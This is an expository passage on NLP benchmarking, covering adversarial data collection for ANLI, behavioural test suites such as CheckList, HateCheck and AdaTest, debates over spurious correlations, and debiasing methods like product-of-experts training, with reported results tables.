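Items that people write to fool a model can also have debatable labels, even when the checkers agree. In one ANLI passage, a man gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The writer and both checkers chose "contradiction", since "some" suggests "not all". The model's label was "entailment", which is correct under the standard logical reading of "some". An expert who reviewed 500 items from each round flagged only 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable, so such cases are probably a small minority in ANLI.

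### Bowman and Dahl's four criteria

The most direct attack on the whole approach came from Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* They accept that the existing benchmarks were broken. In their view, a good one must meet four criteria:

- **Validity.** A clearly better score means that a system is better at the task, so the items must cover the full range of language the task involves and contain few artifacts.
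- **Reliable labels.** The makers remove mistakes and handle legitimate disagreement properly.
- **Statistical power.** The test is large or hard enough to detect differences that matter. A few thousand items can usually separate 80% from 81%, but separating 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.
- **No reward for bias.** Between two otherwise equal systems, the test favours the one without harmful social biases.

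Bowman and Dahl, who use the term "adversarial filtering" for both procedures, argue that selecting items a model fails does not ensure that the test is valid. If the model already handles negation well, items with negation disappear from the test, and the test will miss a later model's errors on negation.

Selecting items that one model gets wrong also favors models that make different errors. Suppose that model A gets 100 items wrong in a pool of 1,000, and those 100 become the test. Model B also gets 100 wrong, but a different 100. Both models are 90% accurate on the pool, yet A scores 0% on the test and B scores 100%. Real models share many of their errors, so the effect is smaller in practice, but BERT's lead over RoBERTa on rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI is an example.

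Adversarial items can improve statistical power, since hard items separate good systems with less data. But this advantage depends on reliable labels, and Phang and colleagues found filtering weak in that respect. Bowman and Dahl would rather repair ordinary benchmarks, though they see a use for occasional competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid items that fool each of several systems. In these competitions, people write items against every system, so no system is disadvantaged by being the only target.

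### The case for adversarial writing

Kiela and colleagues defend the method by arguing that when people rely on a system, its worst-case performance matters more than its average. They concede that nobody can write items against a model that does not exist yet, and propose targeting several architectures at once to make the items less specific to any one model.

Some evidence also counts against the prediction that coverage will narrow. Bartolo and colleagues found that questions written against a model were more diverse overall than ordinary SQuAD questions. They used more paraphrase and comparison, and more often required the reader to combine several facts. This finding concerns human writers, who can respond to a model's strengths by inventing new kinds of question, which a filter cannot do.

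Whether adversarial data helps in training depends on the test data. In 2021 Kaushik, Kiela, Lipton and Yih compared adversarial with ordinary data collection for question answering in a large randomised study. As Phang and colleagues summarise it, training on the adversarial data improved performance on other adversarial datasets but lowered it on data from other sources. ANLI's good results are consistent with this, because Nie and colleagues mixed their data with SNLI and MultiNLI and tested mostly on those datasets and on stress tests derived from MultiNLI.

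One or a few rounds may also not be enough. Phang and colleagues cite an experiment by Wallace and colleagues in which models trained on data from many successive rounds performed better. Over many rounds, writers can move from one weakness to the next, so the combined data could cover more of the task than any single round. That would answer part of Bowman and Dahl's objection for training data, but a test set drawn only from the latest round would still leave out whatever the latest model does well.

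### Where current models stand on ANLI

In 2020, GPT-3 was barely above chance on ANLI when it had only a few examples in its prompt. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight newer language models as the baseline for a study of damaged input. The models received instructions but no training on the task. These are their accuracies on intact items, averaged over the three rounds:

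| Model | ANLI |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned by Nie and colleagues | 56.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4% |

Grok was the only model that reasoned before answering, and its score comes from the first 400 items per task. The others answered directly, with one prompt wording, and some might do better with reasoning. The study includes no Claude model and no OpenAI model newer than GPT-4o, so 77.9% does not show the best that models can do in 2026.

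Models may have less room to improve on ANLI than their scores suggest. When ANLI was collected, individual checkers agreed with the writer's label between 84% and 86% of the time, about as often as for SNLI and MultiNLI. The final test sets exclude the items that checkers rejected, so this figure doesn't measure human accuracy on them. But it suggests that a model scoring in the high 80s could be losing points on items that people also disagree about.

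## Can language systems be tested the way software is?

If a model's average benchmark score drops, developers can't tell from the score whether the model has trouble with negation, names or something else. Software engineers, by contrast, usually list what a program should do and write small tests for each item. In *black-box testing*, they ignore the code, so the same tests work on any program that does the same job, including another company's.

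Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted behavioral testing from software engineering to NLP in *Beyond Accuracy* and called their method CheckList. A *behavioral test* checks a model's outputs on inputs designed to test one capability, without looking inside the model. CheckList combines a list of capabilities with three types of test and a free program that generates test cases.

### Testing without a known answer

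Two of CheckList's test types come from an older software technique. A tester normally needs an *oracle*, some way of telling whether an output is correct, but often there isn't one. If a program returns a route as the shortest through a large road network, nobody can easily confirm that no shorter route exists.

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed comparing the outputs for related inputs instead. If every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. A program that gives 34 km one way and 31 km the other has a fault, even if the tester doesn't know the true distance. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) mentions that researchers exposed a fault in Google's map navigation by swapping the origin and the destination. The expected relation can also be an inequality. In an example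 from *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), a search for "software" should return more results than one for "software testing".

Metamorphic tests catch only inconsistency. A program that answered "10 km" to every question would pass the route test.

People can usually supply the correct answers for testing a language model, but labelling thousands of texts is expensive. Metamorphic tests avoid this cost because they work on unlabelled text. Attacks with typos and synonyms also count as metamorphic tests, since they assume the label stays the same.

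### Capabilities and test types

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities as a starting point: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms and antonyms, for example), robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, names, fairness, time, negation, coreference (whom "he" or "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. Testers try to write up to three types of test for each one. For a sentiment classifier they could look like this:

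- **Minimum functionality test.** The tester writes simple inputs with known labels, as in a programmer's unit test. "The food is not poor" must come out as positive or neutral.
- **Invariance test.** The tester makes an edit that should not affect the prediction. If a tweet asks an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba, changing "Cuba" to "Canada" should leave its sentiment the same. A model that fails is oversensitive.
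- **Directional expectation test.** The tester makes an edit with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

The capabilities form the rows of a grid and the test types its columns. A shortened version of the paper, *Beyond Accuracy* (2021), shows part of the grid for Google's sentiment service, with the share of cases it failed:

| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
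|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Names | 0.0% | 20.8% | – |
| Negation | 76.4% | – | – |

### From one template to hundreds of cases

A tester can turn one sentence into a template, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}." With five negations ("didn't", "can't say I" and so on), six verbs ("love", "like" and so on) and ten things ("food", "flight" and so on), a program can generate every combination, which gives 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 sentences, all negative. The language model RoBERTa can help fill the lists. For the gap in "I really ___ the flight", it predicts "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts these into positive and negative.

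The failure rate is the fraction of cases that fail. In an invariance test, each case consists of a text and its edited versions. Ribeiro and colleagues count a failure only if the prediction changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1.

Suppose a test has 300 sentences, 60 for each of five negations, and a model handles every negation except "can't say I". The model fails 60 of the 300 sentences, or 20%. If the tester adds five more negations that the model can handle, with 60 sentences each, the same model fails 60 of 600, or 10%. The failure rate therefore depends on which words the tester includes, and a tester learns more by looking at which sentences failed.

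### Failures in systems with high scores

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models that scored 92.7% and 94.8% on film-review sentences. These are some of the failure rates:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly positive or negative: "I despised that aircraft." | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
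| Add a random web address or user name | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 96.8% | 90.8% | 81.6% | 55.4% | 54.8% |

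The published tests overstate how often these systems failed overall, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose to show tests with high failure rates. It is still surprising that BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews, did better than the companies' services on almost every test that did not require a "neutral" answer, since the companies offered those services for use on social media.

BERT scored 91.5% on film-review sentences that contained a negation, but failed most of the test cases generated from a template about a plane. Real reviews probably contain other clues to the reviewer's opinion, which the template leaves out.

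All the commercial services passed a simple fairness test by labelling sentences such as "I am a black woman" neutral. BERT always labelled such sentences negative when they contained "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when they contained "Asian" or "straight".

For duplicate questions, BERT and RoBERTa were about 91% accurate on the Quora benchmark, above the human estimate. Their failure rates on simple pairs were often far above the 50% expected from guessing:

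| Question pair | Correct answer | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Mark Wright a photographer? / Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer? | Different | 78.4% | 78.0% |
| Does Anna love Benjamin? / Is Benjamin loved by Anna? | Duplicate | 65.8% | 98.6% |
| Does Danielle support Alyssa? / Is Danielle supported by Alyssa? | Different | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| Is Nicole related to Heather? / Is Heather related to Nicole? | Duplicate | 81.8% | 100.0% |
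| Is Sean hurting Ethan? / Is Ethan hurting Sean? | Different | 71.4% | 100.0% |

RoBERTa's answers to the pairs about Anna, Danielle and Nicole fit the rule that two questions are duplicates if the names come in the same order and different if the order is swapped. But that rule gives the right answer for Sean and Ethan, where RoBERTa supposedly failed every time. A labelling mistake may explain this. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) noticed in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* that the released suite labelled the cases in this test as duplicates, apparently by accident. If the published failure rate came from the same labels, RoBERTa had answered all of them correctly.

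A large BERT model scored an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. But when given "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and asked who is not an actor, it answered "Mark", and it failed every case of this type. Choosing the name next to the word repeated in the question would produce the same wrong answer. The model also relied on stereotypes. When told that a man was not a doctor and a woman was, it picked the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. With the sexes reversed, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time.

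### Do people find more bugs this way?

Ribeiro and colleagues invited the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service to use CheckList in a session of about five hours. The team already tested the model on public benchmarks and on its own test sets, including one for negation, and had fixed many bugs that customers reported. The team thought of about 30 tests, and there was time to implement about 20. Some were new to the researchers, such as tests for hashtags like "#IHateYou" and for implicit negation ("I wish it was good"). The team found many previously unknown bugs and said it would adopt the method. There was no comparison session without CheckList, so some of these bugs might have turned up in any five hours of concentrated testing.

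The second study did include a comparison. Eighteen people with NLP experience, eight from industry and ten from universities, had two hours to test a BERT model for duplicate questions. Ribeiro and colleagues divided them equally into three groups and asked only for minimum functionality tests. The table gives averages per person:

| | No help | List of capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
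|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People given both a list of capabilities and templates wrote more than twice as many tests as those without help and found almost three times as many bugs. The list alone accounted for most of the extra bugs. Adding templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, a difference that is uncertain with six people per group. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, and another person who re-rated them gave nearly identical results.

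### HateCheck: a suite for one task

CheckList lets its users decide what to test. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) chose the tests in *HateCheck*, a suite for hate speech detection, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote hateful posts to condemn them, so the suite includes tests for this.

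HateCheck has 29 tests with 3,728 cases, most of them generated from templates. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hate, and the other eleven use harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, much as in a contrast set. Five annotators checked each case, and Röttger and colleagues removed any case that fewer than four of them labeled as intended, along with other cases from the same templates.

They tested two BERT models, fine-tuned on different collections of tweets, and two commercial services: Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, and SiftNinja. These are their accuracies:

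| Test | Correct label | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Hateful | 87.2% | 75.9% | 100.0% | 4.5% |
| "No [group] deserves to die." | Not hateful | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| "I love [group]." | Not hateful | 21.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Not hateful | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
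| All cases | – | 63.2% | 60.2% | 76.6% | 33.2% |

Perspective seems to have labelled sentences by their hateful phrases without accounting for the words that reversed their meaning. SiftNinja scored well on the harmless sentences only because it labelled almost everything harmless. The overall score is less useful, because about 69% of the cases are hateful and a program that flagged every text would outscore both BERT models.

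The templates use each group's name equally often, so the suite also shows when a model treats groups unequally. One BERT model correctly classified 35% of the cases about women, but 69% to 74% of the same sentences about the other six groups. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten languages.

### AdaTest: a model proposes, a person selects

People still have to think of the tests, and they may not think of the right ones. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, handed this part to a language model in a tool called AdaTest. It works in a loop:

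1. The tester chooses a topic, such as negated praise, and provides a few tests.
2. The tool puts about seven of them into a prompt, and GPT-3 writes many similar ones.
3. The tool runs the new tests on the system under test and places the clearest failures at the top.
4. The tester accepts the valid ones, which go into the next prompt.

Step 4 requires a person because GPT-3 often generated tests with the wrong expected answer. For example, one test would fail a sentiment classifier for labeling "I am tired of being silenced" as negative.

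Each round can bring the tests closer to a weakness. One tester began with "This is not good", which Microsoft's classifier gave a 0% probability of being positive. The probability rose to 28% for "I didn't think the pizza was any good" and, a few suggestions later, to 94% for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

Ten people with a machine-learning background used both AdaTest and CheckList, with eight minutes per task, and found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Another 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that Perspective rated as toxic. They found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with a tool similar to Dynabench. They always used AdaTest second, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that the earlier practice could account for at most a 2.5-fold improvement.

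*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes AdaTest++, a later version of AdaTest that displays the topics as a tree and lets testers mark a result "Not sure".

### Objections and replies

Template sentences are artificial, and few customers would write "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." Ribeiro and colleagues reply that invariance and directional tests can use real text, in their case tweets to airlines, and that minimum functionality tests are meant to be easy. If a system can't handle "The food is not poor," the sentence's difficulty doesn't explain the failure. In HateCheck, only 23 of the original 3,901 cases were flagged as unrealistic, each by a single annotator, though a realistic sentence may still be rare in practice.

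A suite of invented cases helps to locate a weakness, but the failure rate on those cases doesn't estimate how often a system will fail in use. Only 5% to 6% of the tweets on which Röttger and colleagues trained their models were hateful, compared with 69% of the cases in HateCheck. Röttger's and Ribeiro's teams both present their suites as a complement to ordinary test sets.

Passing a test shows only that the system lacks the particular weakness tested. Microsoft's classifier had passed every CheckList case for negated praise, yet AdaTest users found failures on that topic within minutes. It had also passed the fairness test, but AdaTest soon found that it labelled "I am a racial minority" negative. AdaTest also misses failures. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) reports that a rival tool quickly found about five more kinds of bug for each of six concepts on which AdaTest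 users had already "fixed" a model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the commercial services were "just not unfair enough to fail these simple tests", and point out that software tests are limited in the same way. In practice, developers keep adding tests and rerun the old ones on every new version.

Overconfident models can also pass some directional tests too easily. On the sentiment suite, Luz de Araujo and Roth measured an average confidence of 0.97. A prediction at that level can rise by at most 0.03, so it cannot fail a test that allows increases of up to 0.1.

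Developers who find a weakness will want to train it away, and the obvious training data are the failed tests. Luz de Araujo and Roth fine-tuned BERT on a mixture of ordinary data and CheckList cases. They then tested it on new cases of the same tests, on tests they had left out of training, and on whole capabilities they had left out. They report a combined score for the suite and the ordinary test set, from which these approximate pass rates follow:

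| Task | Ordinary training | Same tests, new cases | Test left out | Capability left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 61% | 97% | 91% | 71% |
| Duplicate questions | 63% | 96% | 68% | 60% |
| Reading comprehension | 56% | 98% | 54% | 52% |

In reading comprehension, the model learned almost nothing that helped with other tests. A developer who looked only at the 98% would think the problem was solved. Sentiment models gained more broadly, so training on a suite can sometimes help.

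Training on the suite alone, after ordinary training, did much more harm. The share of SQuAD questions that BERT answered exactly right fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Mixing in ordinary data prevented the loss. An earlier paper, *Checking HateCheck* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022), found a similar pattern in hate speech detection. Training on HateCheck improved results on held-out tests and target groups, but not on held-out classes of tests, and it lowered scores on ordinary tweets.

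Ribeiro and Lundberg propose using AdaTest to write new tests after every round of training. When they trained a sentiment model to stop labelling neutral statements about immigration as negative, it began to label "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. Another round of testing exposed the new bug, and further training fixed it. They also tested models that detect duplicate questions on a separate set of difficult paraphrases. Training on CheckList cases lowered accuracy from 44.4% to 32.9%, while using repeated rounds of AdaTest instead raised it to 53.8%. Tests lose their value as tests once a model has trained on them, but AdaTest makes them easy to replace.

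## When is a correlation in the data a fault, and can its influence be removed?

Training a model on the tests it failed repairs one weakness at a time. Removing the correlations that cause the failures would be a more general remedy, but researchers must first decide which correlations are faults. The correlation between "cat" and contradiction is clearly a fault. "Amazing" is a harder case, because it really is more common in favourable film reviews, and a model that relies on it will usually be right.

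Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position, which is that both correlations are spurious. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of one word, gives any information about the label:

p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels), for every label y and every feature xᵢ

If no single word were correlated with the label, each of the three NLI labels would have a probability of one third given any word. Gardner and colleagues argue that a word contributes to the meaning of a text only in combination with others, since a writer can negate "amazing" or use it sarcastically. They accept that the correlation between "amazing" and positive reviews is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews. It becomes a problem when researchers treat a model's score as evidence of language understanding, because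 a model can reach that score without combining any words.

### A statistical test for single words

To find words that break this condition, Gardner and colleagues calculate

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of examples with the word, p̂ is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the expected share. Suppose a word occurs in 1,000 NLI examples and 45% of them are contradictions, compared with an expected 33.3%. The difference is 0.117 and the denominator is 0.0149, so z is about 7.8. If the word occurred in only ten examples, the same 45% would give a z of about 0.8, which could easily be chance.

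SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, and some will deviate by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their 1% significance level by the number of words, which puts the threshold at a z of about 5. A great many words still exceeded it. Pointwise mutual information, which Gururangan and colleagues had used, ranks words by p̂ alone, so it misses common words that lean slightly toward one label. The z test detects them. "For" and "to" had the highest z values for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment.

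A word can have a high z and still barely help predict the label. If a word occurred in 100,000 examples and 35% of them were contradictions, z would be about 11. Gardner and colleagues therefore also checked whether models use words with a high z. They gave single-word inputs to a version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, that had been fine-tuned on SNLI. The model gave entailment 14.7 percentage points more probability for the 50 words most strongly tied to that label than for the 50 least tied to it. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They concede that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

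They also applied the test to verb-preposition combinations in parsing data. Many combinations from the parsing contrast set were near or above the threshold, which may explain the parser's low contrast consistency. But they did not regard every strong correlation there as an artifact. For example, a phrase with "of" almost never attaches to the verb "have" because English rarely allows it.

### Why more data does not help

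Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who draws examples from an unbiased pool and sometimes rejects one. Whenever "amazing" turns up in an unfavourable review, the writer discards the review with probability r and draws again. For every favourable review with the word that the writer keeps, 1 − r unfavourable ones remain, so the favourable share is

1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

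With r = 0.1, the share is 52.6% instead of 50%. The expected z is about 0.5 for 100 reviews with the word and 5.3 for 10,000. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 52.6% and only makes the deviation easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues say the result resembles what human bias does to a dataset, but they do not claim that writers work like this. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, but not if they all picked up the same habit from the instructions.

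Minimal edits can break the correlation if they change the label about half of the time. Suppose 80% of the reviews containing a word are favourable, and editors leave that word alone. If they flip half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones, 50% of the edited reviews with the word are favourable. If they flip every review, only 20% are favourable, and the correlation is reversed. Kaushik and colleagues had every label flipped, so their edited reviews balanced such words only when combined with the originals.

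In the BoolQ contrast sets, 43% of the edits involving the median word changed the label, and almost no word in the edited questions deviated significantly. In the IMDb contrast sets, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews showed deviations much like those in the originals. The proof behind this advice assumes that the choice of words to edit is unrelated to whether the label changes. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that human editors can't meet this assumption, and offer the result as a guideline.

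### Pizza, sushi and negation

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a word's correlation with the label is separate from its effect on the label. In a set of 100 restaurant reviews, 50 about pizza and 50 about sushi, 40 of the pizza reviews might be favourable but only 10 of the sushi reviews. "Pizza" would then predict a favourable label, yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review would not change the reviewer's opinion. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a model *counterfactually invariant* if its prediction stays the same when an irrelevant part of the input changes.

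Conversely, a dataset can pass Gardner and colleagues' test even though every word in it matters. Suppose "was great", "wasn't great", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common. Each word then occurs equally often in favourable and unfavourable reviews, so none predicts the label on its own, but replacing any one of them with its opposite reverses the opinion.

A dataset will rarely pass the test that no single word be informative about the label. In Eisenstein's small artificial grammar, all words are uninformative only if the food is unrelated to the opinion and exactly half of the favourable and half of the unfavourable sentences contain a negation. A larger grammar would add more such conditions. Ordinary language breaks these conditions even when writers are unbiased, so failing the test doesn't by itself show that data collection went wrong.

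Eisenstein would focus on words that predict the label even though changing them should not affect it. The link between "pizza" and praise is fragile because reviewers elsewhere may dislike pizza, whereas "amazing" would stop indicating praise only if its meaning changed. Researchers need some knowledge of the task to make this distinction, and Eisenstein argues that no purely statistical definition can replace that knowledge.

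His distinction does not settle the best-known case, the link between negation and contradiction in NLI. Adding "not" to a hypothesis often does change the correct label, so negation, unlike "pizza", is relevant to the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that most spurious features in NLP are also relevant to the label in this way. There is still good reason to distrust the correlation because, as *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out, it holds in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions.

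### How much balancing is too much?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that any word can mislead a model, but doubt that balancing the data is the answer. They begin with a tiny training set in which every single word is balanced:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Favourable |
| very bad | Unfavourable |
| not good | Unfavourable |
| not bad | Favourable |

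A model can learn this set perfectly by memorising the four pairs. It will then misjudge "not very good", because the phrase contains "very good". To prevent this, the researchers would have to balance pairs of words too, then groups of three, and so on. If they balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, each complete text would occur equally often with every label, and a model could learn nothing from the set. Schwartz and Stanovsky do not know whether a useful level of balancing exists between balancing single words and balancing every combination.

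They also argue that models need some of these correlations. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader should assume this unless told otherwise. A model could not learn this default from a dataset with equal numbers of happy and unhappy recipients. They concede that a model trained on balanced data may still learn facts tied to an explicit context, such as who was president in a given year, but point out that writers leave much of the context unstated. Their alternatives to balancing include giving models more context and training them to ask for it or abstain when it is missing.

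This objection concerns training data, and Gardner and colleagues say only that such data should "presumably" meet their condition. A model can still learn defaults elsewhere, and a balanced test set checks whether it can set them aside when the text requires it. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that partial balancing can improve generalisation, so the dispute is mostly about how much to balance the data.

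### Giving less weight to examples that contain the cue

Researchers can also leave the dataset unchanged and alter how a model learns from it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization*, weighted each training example by 1 / P(label | hypothesis), which they estimated with a hypothesis-only model. An example has a weight of 1.25 if that model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, and a weight of 10 if the probability is 0.1. In theory, this weighting makes the cues in the hypothesis equally common under every label.

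Zhang and colleagues applied the method to DIIN on MultiNLI, with some smoothing to limit extreme weights. At the setting that left a hypothesis-only model close to chance, DIIN's accuracy on JOCI, where MultiNLI's cues are misleading, rose from 41.2% to 48.6%. Its accuracy on SICK rose only from 56.7% to 57.2%, and on MultiNLI itself it fell from 76.2% to 66.7%. They left open whether the artifacts should not exist at all or are partly natural.

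Deleting the examples that a weak model gets right is much worse. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) did this with a weak model based on word overlap and negation, and BERT's MultiNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 51.7%.

### Product-of-experts training

He and colleagues preferred a method that keeps every example, called *product-of-experts* debiasing. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) developed the same method at the same time. Researchers first train a weak model that can use only the suspected cue. They then freeze it and train the main model alongside it. For each training example, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each label and rescale the results to add up to 1. After training, they use the main model alone.

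Take an example that contains the cue and whose correct label is entailment:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Main model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Rescaled product | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

With the usual training loss, each example pushes the model towards the correct label with a strength of 1 minus the probability that label already has. The main model would get a push of 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 if it were trained alone, but it gets only 1 − 0.89 = 0.11 in the combination, so it learns little from the example. If the weak model gave the correct label a probability of 1, the push would be zero.

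If the correct label is instead neutral, the cue is misleading, and the push towards "neutral" is 1 − 0.07 = 0.93, compared with 0.70 if the main model were trained alone. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the cue fails or is absent.

The method assumes that, given the label, the cue is independent of everything else in the example. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by adding a code that usually matched the label and a second marker that showed when the code was unreliable. In the unreliable cases, the main model learned to give too little probability to the label the code indicated, averaging 22.5% when an unbiased model would have given it about 33%.

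To correct this, Clark and colleagues let the main model learn how much weight to give the weak model's prediction on each example. It sometimes learned to give the weak model no weight, so they added a penalty to discourage this. On Jia and Liang's ADDSENT questions, this version raised a reading comprehension system's F1 score from 42.5 to 51.8, but the system's score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell from 80.6 to 75.9. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because they had no suitable development data and chose the penalty's strength on the test set.

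### What BERT gained on HANS and lost on MultiNLI

For HANS, Clark and colleagues built their weak model from measures of the word overlap between premise and hypothesis. In *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych did the same and compared several methods. These are BERT's accuracies, where guessing would score 50% on HANS:

| Study | Training method | HANS | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
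| Clark and colleagues | Ordinary | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| Clark and colleagues | Product of experts | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| Clark and colleagues | Lower weight for examples the weak model gets right | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| Utama and colleagues | Ordinary | 61.1% | 84.3% |
| Utama and colleagues | Confidence regularization | 69.1% | 84.3% |

The product of experts gained 5.5 points on HANS and lost 1.3 on MultiNLI, but simple reweighting did better on both. Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between runs and suspected that the combined training increased this variation. All of the HANS scores are far below the 100% that BERT reached after training on HANS-like examples, though the debiased models never saw such examples.

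He and colleagues report F1 scores for the "not entailed" label, which can't be compared directly with these accuracies. BERT's scores rose from 7.8 to 70.9 on lexical overlap, from 0.4 to 41.2 on subsequences and from 11.9 to 61.0 on constituents, while its MultiNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. A weak model that saw only the hypothesis, and so could not measure overlap, led to an even higher lexical overlap score of 79.8. Removing the overlap cue therefore can't be the only reason for the improvement on that part of HANS. Chance may also have contributed, since BERT's results on these items vary widely between random seeds.

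Utama and colleagues attribute the loss on ordinary data to cue-bearing examples contributing little to training, which leaves the model with less to learn from overall. Their own method, confidence regularization, first trains an ordinary "teacher" model and records its probabilities for each training example. It then raises each probability to the power 1 − β, where β is the weak model's probability for the correct label, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the teacher gives (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and β is 0.8, the result is about (0.47, 0.26, 0.26). The main model is trained to reproduce these softened probabilities, so it still learns the correct answer, but with less confidence.

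In a comparison by Utama and colleagues, confidence regularization did not lower accuracy on MultiNLI, and it improved accuracy on HANS as much as the product of experts, which scored 69.2%. When they targeted hypothesis-only cues instead, the product of experts did better on MultiNLI's Hard items (79.8%, compared with 78.3% for confidence regularization and 76.8% for ordinary training), but it again lost accuracy on the full set.

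These methods require researchers to know the cue in advance. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) avoids this requirement by training a shallow model to find suspiciously easy examples, and reports gains as large as those from methods that target a known cue. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) derives the weak model from the main model's shallow representations and trains both together. But an example can be easy without containing an artifact, and neither method can distinguish such examples from those with artifacts by ease alone.

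### A small effect on SNLI in 2026

Mathew (2026) reports in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* that debiasing made ELECTRA-small, a compact encoder, less reliant on SNLI's artifacts with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.1%, a difference of about 20 of the 9,824 test items. Agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%, or by about 480 items.

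Mathew gives each example a lower weight the more confident the hypothesis-only model is, whether or not that model is right, and does not multiply probabilities, despite the title. Examples on which the cue makes the hypothesis-only model confident in the wrong label therefore also lose weight, although product-of-experts training emphasises them.

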